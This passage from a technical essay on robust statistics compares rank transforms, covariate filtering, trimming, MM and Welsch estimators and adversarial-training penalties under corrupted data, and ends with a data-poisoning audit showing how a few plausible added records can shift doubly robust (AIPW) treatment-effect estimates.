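of the true covariance, whatever the false cells contain. The first term is the best possible rate for clean data. The second does not grow with the number of variables. As a numerical guarantee, though, the result is weak. If every variable has a standard deviation of at most one, the part of the Kendall bound due to corruption is 268ε, or 2.68 when 1 percent of cells are false, while a covariance between such variables cannot leave the range from −1 to 1. The theorem also assumes that ε is at most 2 percent. Loh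 and Tan attribute that limit to their method of proof.

Errors in the covariances can grow considerably in step 5. If two standardised covariates have a correlation of 0.9, and the estimates of their correlations with the response are off by 0.05 in opposite directions, each coefficient is off by 0.5. Loh and Tan estimate the inverse of the whole covariance matrix directly, assuming that most of its entries are zero. The regression coefficients are ratios of entries in this inverse. The error is again of order √(log p / n) + ε, but the constant depends on the size of the true inverse, which is large when covariates nearly duplicate each other. For one of the two methods they study, the tolerable ε also shrinks in proportion to the number of non-zero entries per row.

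Rank-based covariance matrices can have a breakdown point of 50 percent, but this means only that the matrix stays finite until half the values in a column are corrupted. An adversary can make an individual correlation useless by corrupting far fewer values, 20.6 percent for Spearman's correlation.

Research in 2026 has largely moved towards other methods. According to *Cellwise Outliers*, estimators built from pairwise correlations do well when the bad cells are not adversarial but are likely to suffer when they are. Christidis, Pyneeandee and Cohen Freue (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Cellwise-Robust Ensembles for High-Dimensional Data*, first replace suspicious cells with predictions from the other columns, then calculate correlations from wrapped values instead of ranks. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) derives separate influence functions for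 a bad record and a single bad cell.

### What the coefficient no longer describes

A coefficient on ranks gives the change in the response, or in its rank, when a covariate moves up by one position. The size of that move in the original units depends on where in the distribution it occurs. For a normal covariate, moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile is a change of 0.025 standard deviations, while moving from the 98th to the 99th is a change of 0.27. An insurer therefore cannot read the cost of an extra year of age from such a coefficient. Amengual and colleagues convert coefficients back to the original units using interquartile ranges, since outliers would distort the standard deviations. This restores an average scale, but a single conversion factor cannot account for the uneven spacing between ranks.

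Ranks are evenly spaced, so a linear effect becomes curved when the analyst ranks the covariate. The curve is mild for a normal covariate, whose correlation with its own ranks is 0.977. For an exponential covariate, which is skewed like many incomes and bills, the correlation is 0.87, and a linear function of the ranks explains only 75 percent of the covariate's variance.

Replacing a covariate with its rank weakens the adjustment for a confounder, a covariate that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that treatment has no effect, and that a confounder c with variance one raises both the intensity of treatment and the outcome, one for one. Treatment also varies for unrelated reasons, with variance one. With unlimited data, the estimated treatment effect is 0.5 without adjustment and zero if the regression includes c. If the regression includes the rank of c instead, the estimate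 is still 0.20 when c is exponential and 0.04 when it is normal. A flexible curve in the ranks could remove the remaining bias, but it would have to climb steeply at the top ranks, which would restore some of the leverage that ranking took away from records there.

Ranking the response can create interactions that do not exist. Suppose two medical conditions each raise a patient's cost by two standard deviations of the noise, whether or not the patient has the other. The noise is normal, and 70 percent of patients have neither condition, 10 percent have only the first, 10 percent have only the second and 10 percent have both. Among patients without the second condition, the first raises the average cost percentile from 37 to 75. Among patients with the second, it raises the average only from 75 to 93. An analyst using ranks would conclude that each condition matters less when the other is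 present. Real interactions can shrink or change sign in the same way.

### Corruption that ranks do not stop

Ranking a covariate coded 0 or 1 does not change the fit. The zeros all share one average rank and the ones share another that is n/2 higher, so the coefficient is simply divided by n/2. In the earlier example where 1,000 of 11,000 diagnosis codes are false, the estimated cost of the condition is still 10/11 of the true cost. Each of five patients with a rare code still has a leverage of one fifth.

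Ranking also does little about records that combine ordinary values in an unusual way. *Cellwise Outliers* describes a table of 297 cars in which one model is recorded as reaching 60 miles per hour in zero seconds. Ranking would limit the harm from that entry. But it would leave the recorded width of the Fiat 500 Abarth almost as influential as before, because that width is within the normal range for cars and looks too small only beside the car's other measurements.

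Croux and Dehon, in *Influence functions of the Spearman and Kendall correlation measures*, measured the difference in simulations. They drew samples from a normal distribution with correlation 0.8 and replaced some records, either with an extreme point at (5, −5) or with draws from a normal distribution with correlation −0.8, which look ordinary in each column. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for 50 records, after conversion to the scale of Pearson's correlation.

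| Method | Clean data | 10% at (5, −5) | 10% with opposite correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.05 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| Spearman | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Kendall | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| MCD | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Ranks reduced the error from extreme points by more than half, though the MCD did far better. When the replacement points looked ordinary, Spearman's correlation was no better than Pearson's. The error was also much smaller in that case, because an adversary who must stay within each column's normal range has fewer values to choose from.

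If the adversary may alter every value slightly, ranking can increase the damage. Where many values lie close together, a tiny change in one can move it past hundreds of others. Suppose x and y are unrelated, and half of the x-values lie in a band 0.01 standard deviations wide. An adversary who may move each value by up to 0.01 standard deviations can put those values in the same order as their y-values. Spearman's correlation then rises from zero to 0.25, while Pearson's rises by less than 0.01. In general, Spearman's correlation rises to the square of the share of values in the band. Rounded incomes, prices just below a threshold and test scores can be bunched in this way.

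When values are not bunched together, small changes affect ranks and original values about equally. In the earlier example, where an adversary shifts each value of a normal covariate by 0.1 in the direction of y's sign, the slope tends to 0.08 with either ranks or original values. Random measurement error also attenuates rank correlations because it puts records in the wrong order.

### Standard errors for regressions of ranks on ranks

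Economists often regress ranks on ranks for reasons unrelated to corruption. To measure social mobility, they regress a child's position in the income distribution on the parents' position. A slope near zero means that the parents' position is a poor predictor of the child's. Ranks are convenient here because, unlike logarithms, they are defined for incomes of zero.

Chetverikov and Wilhelm (2023), in *Inference for Rank-Rank Regressions*, show that ordinary regression software reports the wrong standard errors for the slope of a rank-rank regression. The software treats each rank as a fixed measurement, but a rank depends on who else is in the sample. The resulting error is as large as the ordinary sampling error and does not become negligible as the sample grows. For continuous variables, the simplest formula gives the slope a variance of (1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the rank correlation. This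 is correct if the two variables are independent but can be wrong otherwise. For normal data with a correlation of 0.8, the variance that Croux and Dehon report implies that the usual standard error is about 1.5 times the correct value. For some other forms of dependence, the usual standard error is too small, and the confidence interval misses the true slope too often.

The mistake is common. Chetverikov and Wilhelm searched four leading economics journals from January 2013 to February 2024 and found 62 articles that used ranks in regressions. Of the 40 combinations of method and standard error for rank-on-rank regressions, 21 reported no standard errors and only one used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. The bootstrap is valid here only if the analyst recalculates the ranks in each new sample rather than resampling the original ranks. Chetverikov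 and Wilhelm derive a correct formula, which the software package described in *csranks* (2024) implements.

Ties cause a separate problem, because the slope depends on how the analyst ranks them. Take a covariate that is 0 for 90 percent of records and 1 for the rest, and a continuous response that is higher for every 1 than for any 0. If tied records share their average rank, the slope is 1. If each group of tied records gets its lowest rank, the slope is 0.56, and if each gets its highest, the slope is 5. None of these choices is wrong, but a slope of 5 cannot be a correlation, since correlations never exceed 1. Top-coded incomes, where a survey records every income above a limit as the limit, produce such ties.

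The slope is also no longer a rank correlation once the regression includes other covariates. One alternative is to rank each person only among people with the same covariates. *Debiasing Functionals of Conditional Distributions* (Escanciano and Gazzei, 2026) provides a corrected estimator for these conditional ranks, with a limited form of double robustness.

All these corrections concern sampling error and assume the recorded values are right. If an adversary reverses the most extreme 5 percent of records in perfectly ordered data, the slope falls from 1 to 0.71, and a correctly calculated interval narrows around 0.71 as the sample grows. False values can also affect slopes for groups that contain no false records. Studies of regional mobility usually rank everyone in the national distribution and then fit a separate slope for each region, so false incomes in one region change the ranks,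 and possibly the slope, in another.

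## How do ranks compare with removing or discounting suspicious records?

Ranking limits the influence of extreme values but keeps every record in the fit. An analyst can instead remove suspicious records or reduce their weight. Filtering identifies these records from the covariates, while trimming and MM-estimation use the residuals. Unlike the rank transform, these methods leave the coefficients in their original units.

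### Filtering the covariates

Huber regression copes well with bad responses and fails only when covariates are extreme. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, therefore remove extreme covariates before running it. They assume that the analyst has rescaled the covariates so that the clean ones are uncorrelated and have variance one. The method has five steps:

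1. Pair the records at random and replace each pair with the difference between its members, divided by √2. This makes the noise symmetric.
2. Find the direction in which the covariates vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to one, go to step 5.
4. Otherwise, remove some records at random, favouring those far out in that direction, and return to step 2.
5. Run Huber regression on the remaining records.

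In the earlier example of 100 clean records and one planted at (21.2, 21.2), without the pairing, the variance along the diagonal is 9.9 instead of 1, and the planted record accounts for 90 percent of it. If the chance of removal is proportional to the squared distance along the diagonal, the filter has a 90 percent chance of removing the planted record first. Removing it returns the variance to normal and leaves only clean records for Huber regression. Ordinary rank regression keeps the planted record, which shifts each coefficient by −0.45.

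The pairing in step 1 halves the number of records, which doubles the variance of the estimate. It also nearly doubles the corruption rate, because one bad record spoils a pair. An analyst who trusts that the noise is symmetric can skip the pairing.

### Why a normal-looking covariance is enough

Take any direction v of length one. In Huber regression, a record with covariates x and residual r pulls the estimate in this direction with force ψ(r)·v′x, where ψ(r) stays between −k and k. If a share ε of the n remaining records is bad, their average pull is at most

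k × (1/n) Σ_bad |v′x_i| ≤ k√ε × √((1/n) Σ_bad (v′x_i)²).

The clean records counteract this pull in proportion to their variance in direction v, so the error is about the same size as the pull. The filter, unlike Huber's loss, limits the sum on the right. For example, if the variance of the remaining records is below 2 in every direction, the sum divided by n cannot exceed 2, and the error from corruption is of order k√ε.

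The sharper guarantees use stability, which means that leaving out any share ε of a set of records changes its mean by at most δ and its variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. Bad records that remain after filtering can then contribute only about δ²/ε to the variance, which reduces the bound to about kδ. For normal covariates, δ is about ε√log(1/ε), because the most extreme share ε of clean records supplies only about ε·log(1/ε) of the variance. Heavier tails make δ larger, because a few clean records then supply more of the variance and bad records are harder to distinguish from them.

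When k is proportional to the noise, Pensia and colleagues prove the following bounds on the error from corruption, up to constant factors. Sampling error adds σ√(d/n) for normal covariates and σ√(d·log d/n) for the others.

| Clean covariates | Error from corruption | At ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, covariance known | σε√log(1/ε) | 0.021σ |
| Bounded fourth moments, covariance known | σε^(3/4) | 0.032σ |
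| Bounded fourth moments, covariance known only roughly | σ√ε | 0.10σ |

The first rate comes within a factor √log(1/ε) of that of regression depth, which Diakonikolas and colleagues describe as computationally intractable.

Filtering also protects other estimators, such as least absolute deviations, whose error after filtering is at most a constant times the average absolute noise. This bound does not shrink with more records, but it holds even if the noise depends on the covariates, and it is small enough for the estimate to serve as a starting point for Huber regression.

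Pensia and colleagues tested the filter on 200 simulated records with 40 covariates, repeating each experiment 50,000 times. They set the response to 200 in 20 records, and in half of those they also set every covariate to 10. The true coefficient vector had length one, but the error of ordinary least squares was never below 18 and reached 150. The error of least trimmed squares (LTS) without a filter reached 16. Removing 30 records with the filter substantially reduced the errors of both Huber regression and LTS. This was an easy test for a filter, however, because the planted covariates lay about 17 times as far from the centre as those of a typical clean record, and the choice to remove 30 records relied on knowing that 20 were bad.

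In a second experiment, the data had heavy-tailed covariates and noise but no corrupted records. Removing 10 of the 200 records still improved Huber regression and LTS, especially in the worst samples. With lighter tails, removing clean records can make estimates less precise because records with extreme covariates are the most informative. For a single normal covariate, dropping the most extreme 5 percent of values removes 28 percent of the variation, which leaves OLS 72 percent efficient. A filter that stops once the variance looks right avoids most of this loss.

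### What the filter has to assume

The analyst needs to know the approximate covariance of the clean data. Suppose two standardised covariates have a correlation of 0.99, and an adversary adds a record at (1.5, −1.5) to 100 clean ones. Both values are ordinary, but their difference is 21 standard deviations from its mean, and the record's leverage is 0.82. A filter that doesn't rescale the covariates by their clean covariance would miss this record, because even with it included, the variance in the direction where one covariate rises as the other falls is only 0.05, compared with about 2 in the direction where they rise together.

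The third rate in the table applies when the covariance is only partly known, but its proof assumes that the variance is between ½ and 2 in every direction. For two standardised covariates, the correlation can therefore be no stronger than 0.5. Some of the methods that Adil and colleagues compare first estimate the covariance robustly, which requires a number of records proportional to d².

The method also needs an upper limit on ε, and its proofs for Huber regression assume that the noise is independent of the covariates. Independence fails if, for example, medical costs vary more among sicker patients.

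Pensia and colleagues find that corrupted covariates add no term in ε to the error when the responses depend on the altered values. This happens, for example, when an experimenter accidentally gives some patients ten times the planned dose and records the dose they really received. A false diagnosis code is different, because the patient's costs depend on the true condition. The filter also cannot detect such a code.

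### Trimming and MM-estimation

The classical high-breakdown methods use residuals to identify suspicious records. LTS fits only about half of the records, those with the smallest squared residuals. For n records and d coefficients, *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) gives its highest possible breakdown point as (⌊(n − d)/2⌋ + 1)/n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That is 49 percent for 100 records and three coefficients. But LTS is very imprecise on clean data, where Yu and colleagues put its efficiency at about 8 percent.

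MM-estimation, which Victor Yohai introduced in 1987, keeps the high breakdown point and recovers most of the precision. It starts from a fit with a high breakdown point, often an S-estimate, which minimises a robust measure of the spread of the residuals. It then fixes that spread, σ̂, and improves the fit with a loss that levels off for large residuals. A common choice is Tukey's bisquare, for which

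ψ(r) = r(1 − (r/cσ̂)²)² if |r| < cσ̂, and zero otherwise.

With c = 4.685, the efficiency for normal noise is 95 percent, and a record more than 4.685σ̂ from the fit has no influence, whatever its leverage. Yu and colleagues recommend c = 3.44, which lowers the efficiency to 85 percent but makes the estimate less sensitive to outliers.

In one simulation, the true slope was 1, and 10 of 100 records had a covariate of 10 and a response of 50. The mean squared error of the slope estimate was 13.2 for OLS, 13.6 for Huber regression, 0.079 for LTS and 0.013 for MM-estimation. On clean data, OLS had an error of 0.010.

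MM-estimation did well because a line through the planted records would have fitted the others very badly. An adversary can plant records whose line fits the others less badly, such as the cluster that Croux and colleagues used to mislead high-breakdown rank regression. If that cluster makes up 10 percent of the data, the average bisquare loss, as a share of its maximum, is 0.21 at the true coefficients and 0.13 at the false ones that fit the cluster. Exactly minimizing the MM criterion would therefore give the wrong coefficients. A covariate filter would catch this cluster easily, since its covariates are far from those of the other records.

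Residuals can reveal some false diagnosis codes. In the earlier example, the condition really adds $3,000 to costs. If other variation in costs has a standard deviation of $1,000, an MM fit with c = 4.685 estimates about $2,880, slightly better than the $2,830 from rank regression. If the standard deviation is $10,000, the MM fit estimates about $2,730, no better than OLS.

Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, criticise the habit of choosing constants such as 4.685 for their efficiency on clean data. They study the centre and spread of a single variable. If the outliers lie mostly on one side, the median and Huber's estimator don't converge on the true centre as the sample grows, but Tukey's estimator does if the outliers are few enough and far enough out.

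A valid confidence interval requires an estimate of the clean data's spread, but contamination biases the usual robust measures of spread. If 10 percent of otherwise normal data lies far out on one side, the median absolute deviation overstates the clean data's standard deviation by about 15 percent. Klooster and Nielsen suggest that least trimmed squares (LTS) may be preferable under contamination despite its low efficiency on clean data.

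### The Welsch estimator

The Welsch estimator, from the 1970s, reduces the weight of large residuals smoothly instead of cutting them off. It minimises the sum of

(1 − exp(−τr²/2)) / τ,

which gives a record with residual r the weight exp(−τr²/2). For normal noise with variance one, its efficiency is (1 + 2τ)^(3/2) / (1 + τ)³. At τ = 0.2, this is 96 percent, and the weight is 0.08 for a residual of 5 and 0.00005 for a residual of 10.

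Like the bisquare criterion, the Welsch criterion can have several local minima. Hammouda, Ndaoud and Seghouane (2025), in *Robust Regression Under Adversarial Contamination*, prove that it has only one within a certain distance of the true coefficients. Their algorithm starts from the least absolute deviations fit, which is close enough if the covariates are clean. If the adversary corrupts a share ε of the responses and the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the error is of order √(d/n) + ε, up to a logarithmic factor. If every corrupted response is far enough from the truth, the term in ε disappears, because the estimator gives those records almost no weight, whereas under Huber's loss they would keep a constant influence on the fit. In simulations with 10 percent of responses corrupted, the Welsch estimator was much less biased than Huber regression. With 20 percent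 corrupted, it was slightly better than Tukey's bisquare and similar methods.

These results require clean covariates because a corrupted record can pull the starting fit too far off for the algorithm to recover. With one planted record at (21.2, 21.2) and a response of zero, least absolute deviations gives starting coefficients of (1.71, 0.71) instead of the true (2, 1). The planted record's residual is −51, so the Welsch step gives it no weight and recovers the true coefficients. If the record is at (60, 60), the starting fit is (0.50, −0.50) and passes exactly through it. The record therefore gets full weight, and for τ = 0.2 the algorithm stays near the wrong answer.

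Hammouda and colleagues remark that filtering the covariates first would extend all their guarantees to this case. Filtering would remove the record at (60, 60), but the remark relies on the weaker form of stability, which only keeps the variance of the remaining records within fixed limits. In the argument above for Huber regression, that property alone gives an error of order √ε instead of ε.

### Suppressing a minority or explaining it

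A suspicious record may be correct. Yu and colleagues fit a line to lung cancer deaths in 11 countries in 1950 against cigarette consumption in 1930. The United States had the highest consumption but relatively few deaths. Dropping it raises the OLS slope from 0.23 to 0.37 deaths per million for each additional cigarette per person, but raises the MM-estimation slope only from 0.37 to 0.38. The MM-estimation line describes the other ten countries well, but nothing in the data suggests that the American figures are wrong, and a good explanation of smoking and cancer should account for them.

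Huber made a more general objection in his textbook on robust statistics, which Pensia and colleagues quote. He doubted that high-breakdown regression was the right response to groups of records with unusual covariates. If a sizeable minority differs from the rest, he wrote, the statistician's task is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them". For example, if a treatment helps 70 percent of patients and harms 30 percent, a high-breakdown fit may describe the 70 percent accurately without showing that the treatment harms the others.

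Pensia and colleagues present filtering as a response to this problem, but a filter also discards the minority. Filtering has the practical advantage of giving the analyst a list of removed records to investigate, which ranking the covariates does not provide. The analyst can also inspect MM weights to find suspicious records.

### Small errors in every record

If every covariate value may be slightly wrong, there are no bad records to remove. An analyst can instead choose the coefficients that would fit best after the most damaging error within a known limit. Write X for the table of covariates, r = y − Xβ for the residuals, and ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squares. If the adversary may add any table of errors Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ λ, then

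‖y − (X + Δ)β‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + ‖Δβ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + λ‖β‖.

The adversary can reach this limit with Δ = −λrβ′ / (‖r‖‖β‖), which moves each record along β in proportion to its residual. Every residual then grows by the same factor. Minimising the worst-case size of the residuals therefore means minimising

‖y − Xβ‖ + λ‖β‖.

This is the square root of the OLS criterion, plus a penalty on large coefficients. In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) prove the result for a wide class of limits and show that for others the worst case is not a simple penalty.

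*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) showed that if the limit applies to each covariate's column separately, the penalty becomes λΣ|β_j|, as in LASSO. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) limits the error in each individual value to δ, which makes the worst-case sum of squares Σ(|r_i| + δΣ|β_j|)². On data from 442 diabetes patients, the resulting coefficients were almost indistinguishable from LASSO's.

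The penalty can remove the effect of a deliberate attack. In the earlier example, x and y are unrelated, and an adversary shifts each x by 0.1, up when y is positive and down when y is negative. The OLS slope then tends to 0.08, but with a limit of 0.1 standard deviations, the penalised slope is exactly zero.

But it also shrinks real effects when nobody has tampered with the data. For one standardised covariate, noise with standard deviation σ and a limit of δ standard deviations, the slope moves towards zero by

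δσ / √(1 − δ²),

even with unlimited records. If δ is 0.1, a true slope of 1 becomes 0.90 when σ is 1 and 0.70 when σ is 3.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) describes a two-step version without this bias in large samples. This version requires the limit δ to shrink as the sample grows, but rounding and misreporting errors do not shrink as records are added.

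Penalised regression has a further drawback when covariates are correlated. The earlier attack on two covariates with a correlation of 0.99 changed the OLS estimates from (2, 1) to (6.5, −3.5). If the noise has variance one, minimising ‖y − Xβ‖ + λ‖β‖ on the attacked data, with λ matched to the attack, gives about (1.48, 1.46). The sum of the coefficients is nearly right, but the difference between them has almost disappeared. Even on clean data, the same penalty gives (1.56, 1.37).

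The penalty worsens the bias caused by random measurement error. Suppose the true slope and the variances of the covariate and noise are all 1, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Attenuation reduces the OLS slope to 0.8, and a penalty with a limit of 0.5 reduces it further, to 0.31. Bertsimas and Copenhaver contrast the penalty, which guards against the least favourable error in the covariates, with errors-in-variables methods, which use the most favourable correction.

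An analyst may also face both a few badly corrupted records in the current data and small shifts in future data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) combines a penalty against the shifts with a filter-like method against the bad records. Corrupting a fraction ε of the records then adds an error of order √ε to the worst-case loss. The guarantee covers losses that grow no faster than the residual, such as Huber's, but not squared error.

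### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods when an adversary can alter both the covariates and the response of a record. Efficiency is relative to OLS under normal noise, and the figure for Theil–Sen also assumes a normal covariate. All the methods estimate the same slope if the clean data follow a linear model with independent, symmetric noise. The last column shows what the coefficient describes if the relationship differs between records.

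| Method | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Computation | What the coefficient describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 1/n | 100% | One formula | Best linear fit to all records |
| Huber regression | 1/n | 95% | Fast | All records, with less weight on large residuals |
| Wilcoxon rank regression | 1/n | 95.5% | Fast | All records, with the pull of large residuals capped |
| High-breakdown rank regression | Up to 50% | Below 95.5% | Slower; needs LTS and a robust covariance first | Mainly the majority |
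| Theil–Sen | 29.3% | 91.2% | Fast, but practical only for very few covariates | The median slope between pairs of records |
| LTS | Up to 50% | About 8% | Slow to solve exactly; software usually approximates | The half or so that fits best |
| MM-estimation | Up to 50% | 85–95% | Needs a high-breakdown starting fit | Mainly the majority |
| Filtering, then Huber regression | A small fixed share, if the covariance is known | Up to 95%; about half that with pairing | Fast | Records with ordinary covariates |

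## Does double robustness protect against corrupted records?

Double robustness protects an estimate when one of its two models is wrong, but it does not protect against corrupted records. The standard doubly robust estimator is an average in which some records can count many times as much as others. An adversary can reverse the sign of the estimate by adding a few plausible, heavily weighted records, even when both models are correct.

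### Treatment effects and overlap

The methods compared so far estimate regression coefficients. Doubly robust methods usually estimate an average treatment effect, which is how much the mean outcome would differ if everyone rather than no one received a treatment. Comparing the averages of treated and untreated people is not enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, *IP Weighting and Marginal Structural Models* analyzes data on American smokers. Between 1971 and 1982, the 403 who quit gained an average of 4.53 kg and the 1,163 who continued gained 1.98 kg, a difference of 2.55 kg. But the quitters were about three years older and had smoked fewer cigarettes a day, and both differences could affect weight. Adjusting for these and other covariates raises the estimated effect of quitting to 3.44 kg (95 percent interval 2.41 to 4.47).

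*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for such an adjustment to work. The first, unconfoundedness, means that among people with the same covariates, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. The second, overlap, means that people with any given covariates have a real chance of being treated and a real chance of being untreated. If no smoker over 70 ever quit, we could not learn from the data how quitting affects smokers that age. Overlap is poor when some people's chance of treatment is close to 0 or 1.

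An analyst can adjust for the covariates x in two ways. One is to fit an outcome model, which predicts each person's outcome with treatment, μ₁(x), and without it, μ₀(x), and average the difference over everyone. The other is to weight each record using the propensity score e(x), the probability of treatment given the covariates. Treated records get the weight 1/e(x) and untreated records get 1/(1 − e(x)). If doctors treat a fifth of the patients with a mild illness, each treated patient in that group represents five such patients. In the smoking data these weights average 2.0, as they should, because the quitters and the continuing smokers must each represent the whole sample.

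Augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), the standard doubly robust estimator, combines the two. With hats for fitted models and T equal to 1 for treated records and 0 for the rest, it gives each record the score

μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x) + T(y − μ̂₁(x))/ê(x) − (1 − T)(y − μ̂₀(x))/(1 − ê(x)).

The estimate is the average score. The score's first two terms are the outcome model's prediction of the effect, and the other two correct that prediction with weighted residuals.

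### Two chances to be right

The terms of the score with μ̂₁ estimate the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment. To find their bias, treat the fitted models as fixed and drop the subscript. Among people with covariates x, a share e receive the treatment, and their residuals average μ − μ̂. Their average score is therefore

μ̂ + (e/ê)(μ − μ̂),

and subtracting the true mean μ leaves

(e/ê − 1)(μ − μ̂).

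The bias is the average of this product over everyone, which agrees with the formula in *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022). The first factor is zero if the propensity model is right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right, so the bias is zero if either model is right. The estimate of the mean outcome without treatment has a bias of the same form.

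Suppose half of 1,000 patients have mild cases and half have severe ones. With treatment, a mild case spends 10 days in hospital and a severe case spends 20, so the mean stay would be 15 days if everyone were treated. Doctors treat 20 percent of the mild cases and 80 percent of the severe ones, so the treated patients stay 18 days on average. An outcome model that ignores severity predicts 18 days for everyone under treatment, and a propensity model that ignores it gives everyone a 0.5 probability of being treated.

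| Outcome model | Propensity model | AIPW estimate of the treated mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 15 |
| Ignores severity | Right | 15 |
| Right | Ignores severity | 15 |
| Ignores severity | Ignores severity | 18 |

In the last row, the product is (0.2/0.5 − 1)(10 − 18) = 4.8 for mild cases and (0.8/0.5 − 1)(20 − 18) = 1.2 for severe ones, and the average is 3 days. A confounder recorded wrongly throughout the data can lead to this case because it can make both models wrong at once.

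When both models are wrong, the AIPW estimate can also be further from the truth than the outcome model's estimate alone. Suppose the propensity model is right about severe cases but gives mild ones a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.2, and the outcome model still predicts 18 days for everyone. The AIPW estimate is then 3 days, while the outcome model alone gives 18, much closer to the true value of 15. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, quote a warning that the estimator is "possibly doubly fragile" when both models are wrong.

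Because the bias is a product of two errors, an analyst can use machine-learned models whose errors each shrink only slightly faster than n^(−1/4), provided that each record's predictions come from models fitted to other records. With 10,000 records, for example, two errors of 0.1 multiply to 0.01, which equals 1/√n. Ahrens and colleagues caution that common machine-learning methods with default settings may not be accurate enough.

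### What one record can do

All of this assumes that the records are genuine. If an adversary adds one record and the fitted models stay as they were, the estimate changes by

(score of the new record − old estimate) / (n + 1).

For a treated record, the score contains the residual divided by ê(x). Nothing limits the residual, so a single record can move the estimate by any amount, and the breakdown point is 1/n, as for an ordinary mean. Limiting the outcome does not solve this, because ê(x) can be close to zero. If the outcome is 0 or 1 and the model's predictions stay between them, no residual exceeds 1 in size, but a treated record with ê(x) = 0.002 can still have a score of several hundred. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* notes that an AIPW estimate can fall outside the range of possible outcomes.

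Correct models don't prevent this. In the hospital example, an analyst could use the observed averages and treatment rates for mild and severe cases separately, so neither model could have the wrong form. Suppose an adversary then adds ten false records of treated mild cases with stays of zero days. These join 100 genuine records, so the average for treated mild cases falls from 10 days to 9.1, and the estimate falls from 15 days to 14.5. If doctors had treated only ten of the 500 mild cases instead of 100, the same false records would lower the average to 5 days and the estimate to 12.4. In both cases, the two models fit the corrupted data perfectly, and AIPW correctly estimates the treated mean of a population that includes the ten invented patients.

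Poor overlap can make a record influential, as high leverage can in OLS. A treated person's record is influential if few similar people receive the treatment, even if similar people are common. In a randomised trial with two equal groups, every weight is 2, so only an extreme outcome can make a record very influential. In observational data, a record with an unremarkable outcome can also be very influential if its weight is large.

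Other doubly robust estimators share this weakness. In simulations with wrong models, Zhang and colleagues found that a regression weighted by the inverse propensity score gave particularly good protection against bias. For treated records its coefficients solve

Σ (T_i/ê(x_i)) x_i (y_i − x_i′β) = 0.

This is the OLS equation with an additional weight, so a planted record can distort the fit through its outcome, its covariates and its propensity score.

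### An adversary who adds plausible records

A data-poisoning audit for AIPW, published in July 2026, measures how far an estimate can move when the false records have to look genuine. The adversary knows the data and the analysis, and can add records but not alter or delete existing ones. The analyst specifies a catalogue of records that could plausibly arrive, the maximum number that can be added, and any limits on how many can come from one source.

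In the audit's main experiments, the catalogue contains four invented records for each person in the data, all with that person's covariates. Two are treated and two untreated, and each pair has one unusually low outcome and one unusually high one. These outcomes equal the model's prediction plus the 1st or 99th percentile of the residuals in that treatment group, and they must stay within the range of observed outcomes. The adversary may use at most one of each person's four records.

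If the fitted models do not change, adding k records moves the estimate by

Σ (score_j − old estimate) / (n + k).

The contributions add up, so the most damaging k records are those with the largest contributions in the chosen direction. With limits on sources, a program goes through the records from largest contribution to smallest and skips any that would break a limit. This greedy method gives the exact worst case when the limits are nested, as when each contributor belongs to one site.

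Taking the record with the largest contribution first can miss the largest total when the limits cross. Suppose the adversary may add at most one record per site and one per month. The record with the largest contribution, 10, comes from site A in January, and two others, contributing 9 each, come from site A in February and site B in January. Taking the first record rules out the other two, which together would contribute 18.

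In practice the analyst refits both models after new records arrive, which can reduce the effect of an attack. In the version of the hospital example with ten treated mild cases, the formula for fixed models predicts a fall of 5.0 days, but with refitting the fall is only 2.6. The ten false records double the number of treated mild cases, so the estimated propensity score roughly doubles and each record's weight roughly halves.

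To allow for refitting, the audit adds a term to each record's contribution, which becomes

(score − old estimate) + q′H⁻¹U.

Here U is the record's pull on the coefficients of the two models, H⁻¹ converts that pull into a change in the coefficients, and q is the rate at which the AIPW estimate changes with the coefficients. In 337 simulated tests with one added record, including this term reduced the root-mean-square prediction error from 0.0056 to 0.0039.

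Like the influence function, this correction becomes less reliable as the number of added records grows. In the hospital example it is zero, so it misses the absorption. The experiments therefore use it only to choose the records, then refit both models to measure the actual movement. The results below are for attacks chosen this way, and a better choice of records might do more damage.

### How far the estimate moves

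The main simulations used 1,500 records with eight independent normal covariates, a true treatment effect of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. The adversary added 15 records, or 1 percent, to lower the estimate. The table gives the median fall in the estimate after refitting, over 60 simulated data sets.

| Models and added records | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
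| Both models right, chosen records | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
| Outcome model wrong, chosen records | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Propensity model wrong, chosen records | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| Both models right, random records | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

When both models are correct, these falls are about 2, 7 and 25 times the typical error on clean data. When overlap was poor, the attack moved the estimate to about −1.3, although the true effect was 0.5. Adding random plausible records barely changed the estimate because their errors cancelled out. Testing an estimate this way would therefore make it look far safer than it is.

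A wrong outcome model made the attack stronger, probably because it leaves larger residuals, and the catalogue takes its outcomes from those residuals. The attack was weaker with the wrong propensity model, which omits an interaction between two covariates. That model's fitted probabilities are probably less extreme, so the largest weights are smaller.

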